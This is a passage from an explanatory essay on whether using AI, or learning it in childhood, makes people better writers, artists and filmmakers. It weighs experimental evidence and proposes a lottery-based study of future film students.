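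However, using AI to improve a story does not necessarily make someone a better writer. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 1,100 people in all practised creative tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object, with or without a language model. Everyone then did similar tasks unaided. People did better while they had the model, but those who had practised without it tended to do better on the unaided tasks. If the same is true of drawing or editing, a student who relies on AI from the start could produce better coursework but graduate with less skill.

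It is very uncertain whether these results apply to film students, who train for years, because both studies used short verbal tasks and only minutes of practice. Students might also use AI in ways that demand more of them, such as doing the work themselves first, as Connie He's artists did. Trainor makes her students draft by hand, then lets them edit with AI and explain what it changed. No experiment has followed film students over several years to find out whether those who use generators direct, write or animate better than those who don't.

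The order of learning may matter more than the total time spent with AI. Støre argues about reading and writing, as Eza does about drawing, that a child should learn the basic skill before the shortcut. There is little evidence for teaching in that order, but no less than there is for introducing AI early.

### From AI lessons to films

There is no evidence that AI lessons in childhood lead to success in film, and there couldn't be much yet, because the lessons are too new. A child who starts India's new course at eight in 2026 will turn 18 in 2036, and South Korea's new textbooks don't reach classrooms until 2028. Everyone who now makes films with AI learned to do it as a teenager or an adult. Zhang Haohua, the young Chinese director of AI micro-dramas, was about 20 when ChatGPT came out.

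Nobody who had early AI lessons is old enough yet to be compared with people who didn't, so we can't conclude that the lessons are useless. South Korea may eventually supply some evidence, because just over a quarter of its schools now have a special role in AI teaching. But those schools may have had keener teachers and richer parents to begin with, so their graduates might do better anyway. Choosing among the applicant schools by lottery would remove that problem. Researchers could then ask 18-year-olds from the schools that won and lost the lottery to make a short film with the same tools, and have judges rate the films without knowing who made them.

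Even a clear result would apply to tools that had since changed. At Li Yuan's studio in China, for example, the method for keeping characters consistent has already changed. A child who masters a particular generator at eight will almost certainly be using something else at 18, so what she learned about storytelling is more likely to still be useful than her skill with that generator.
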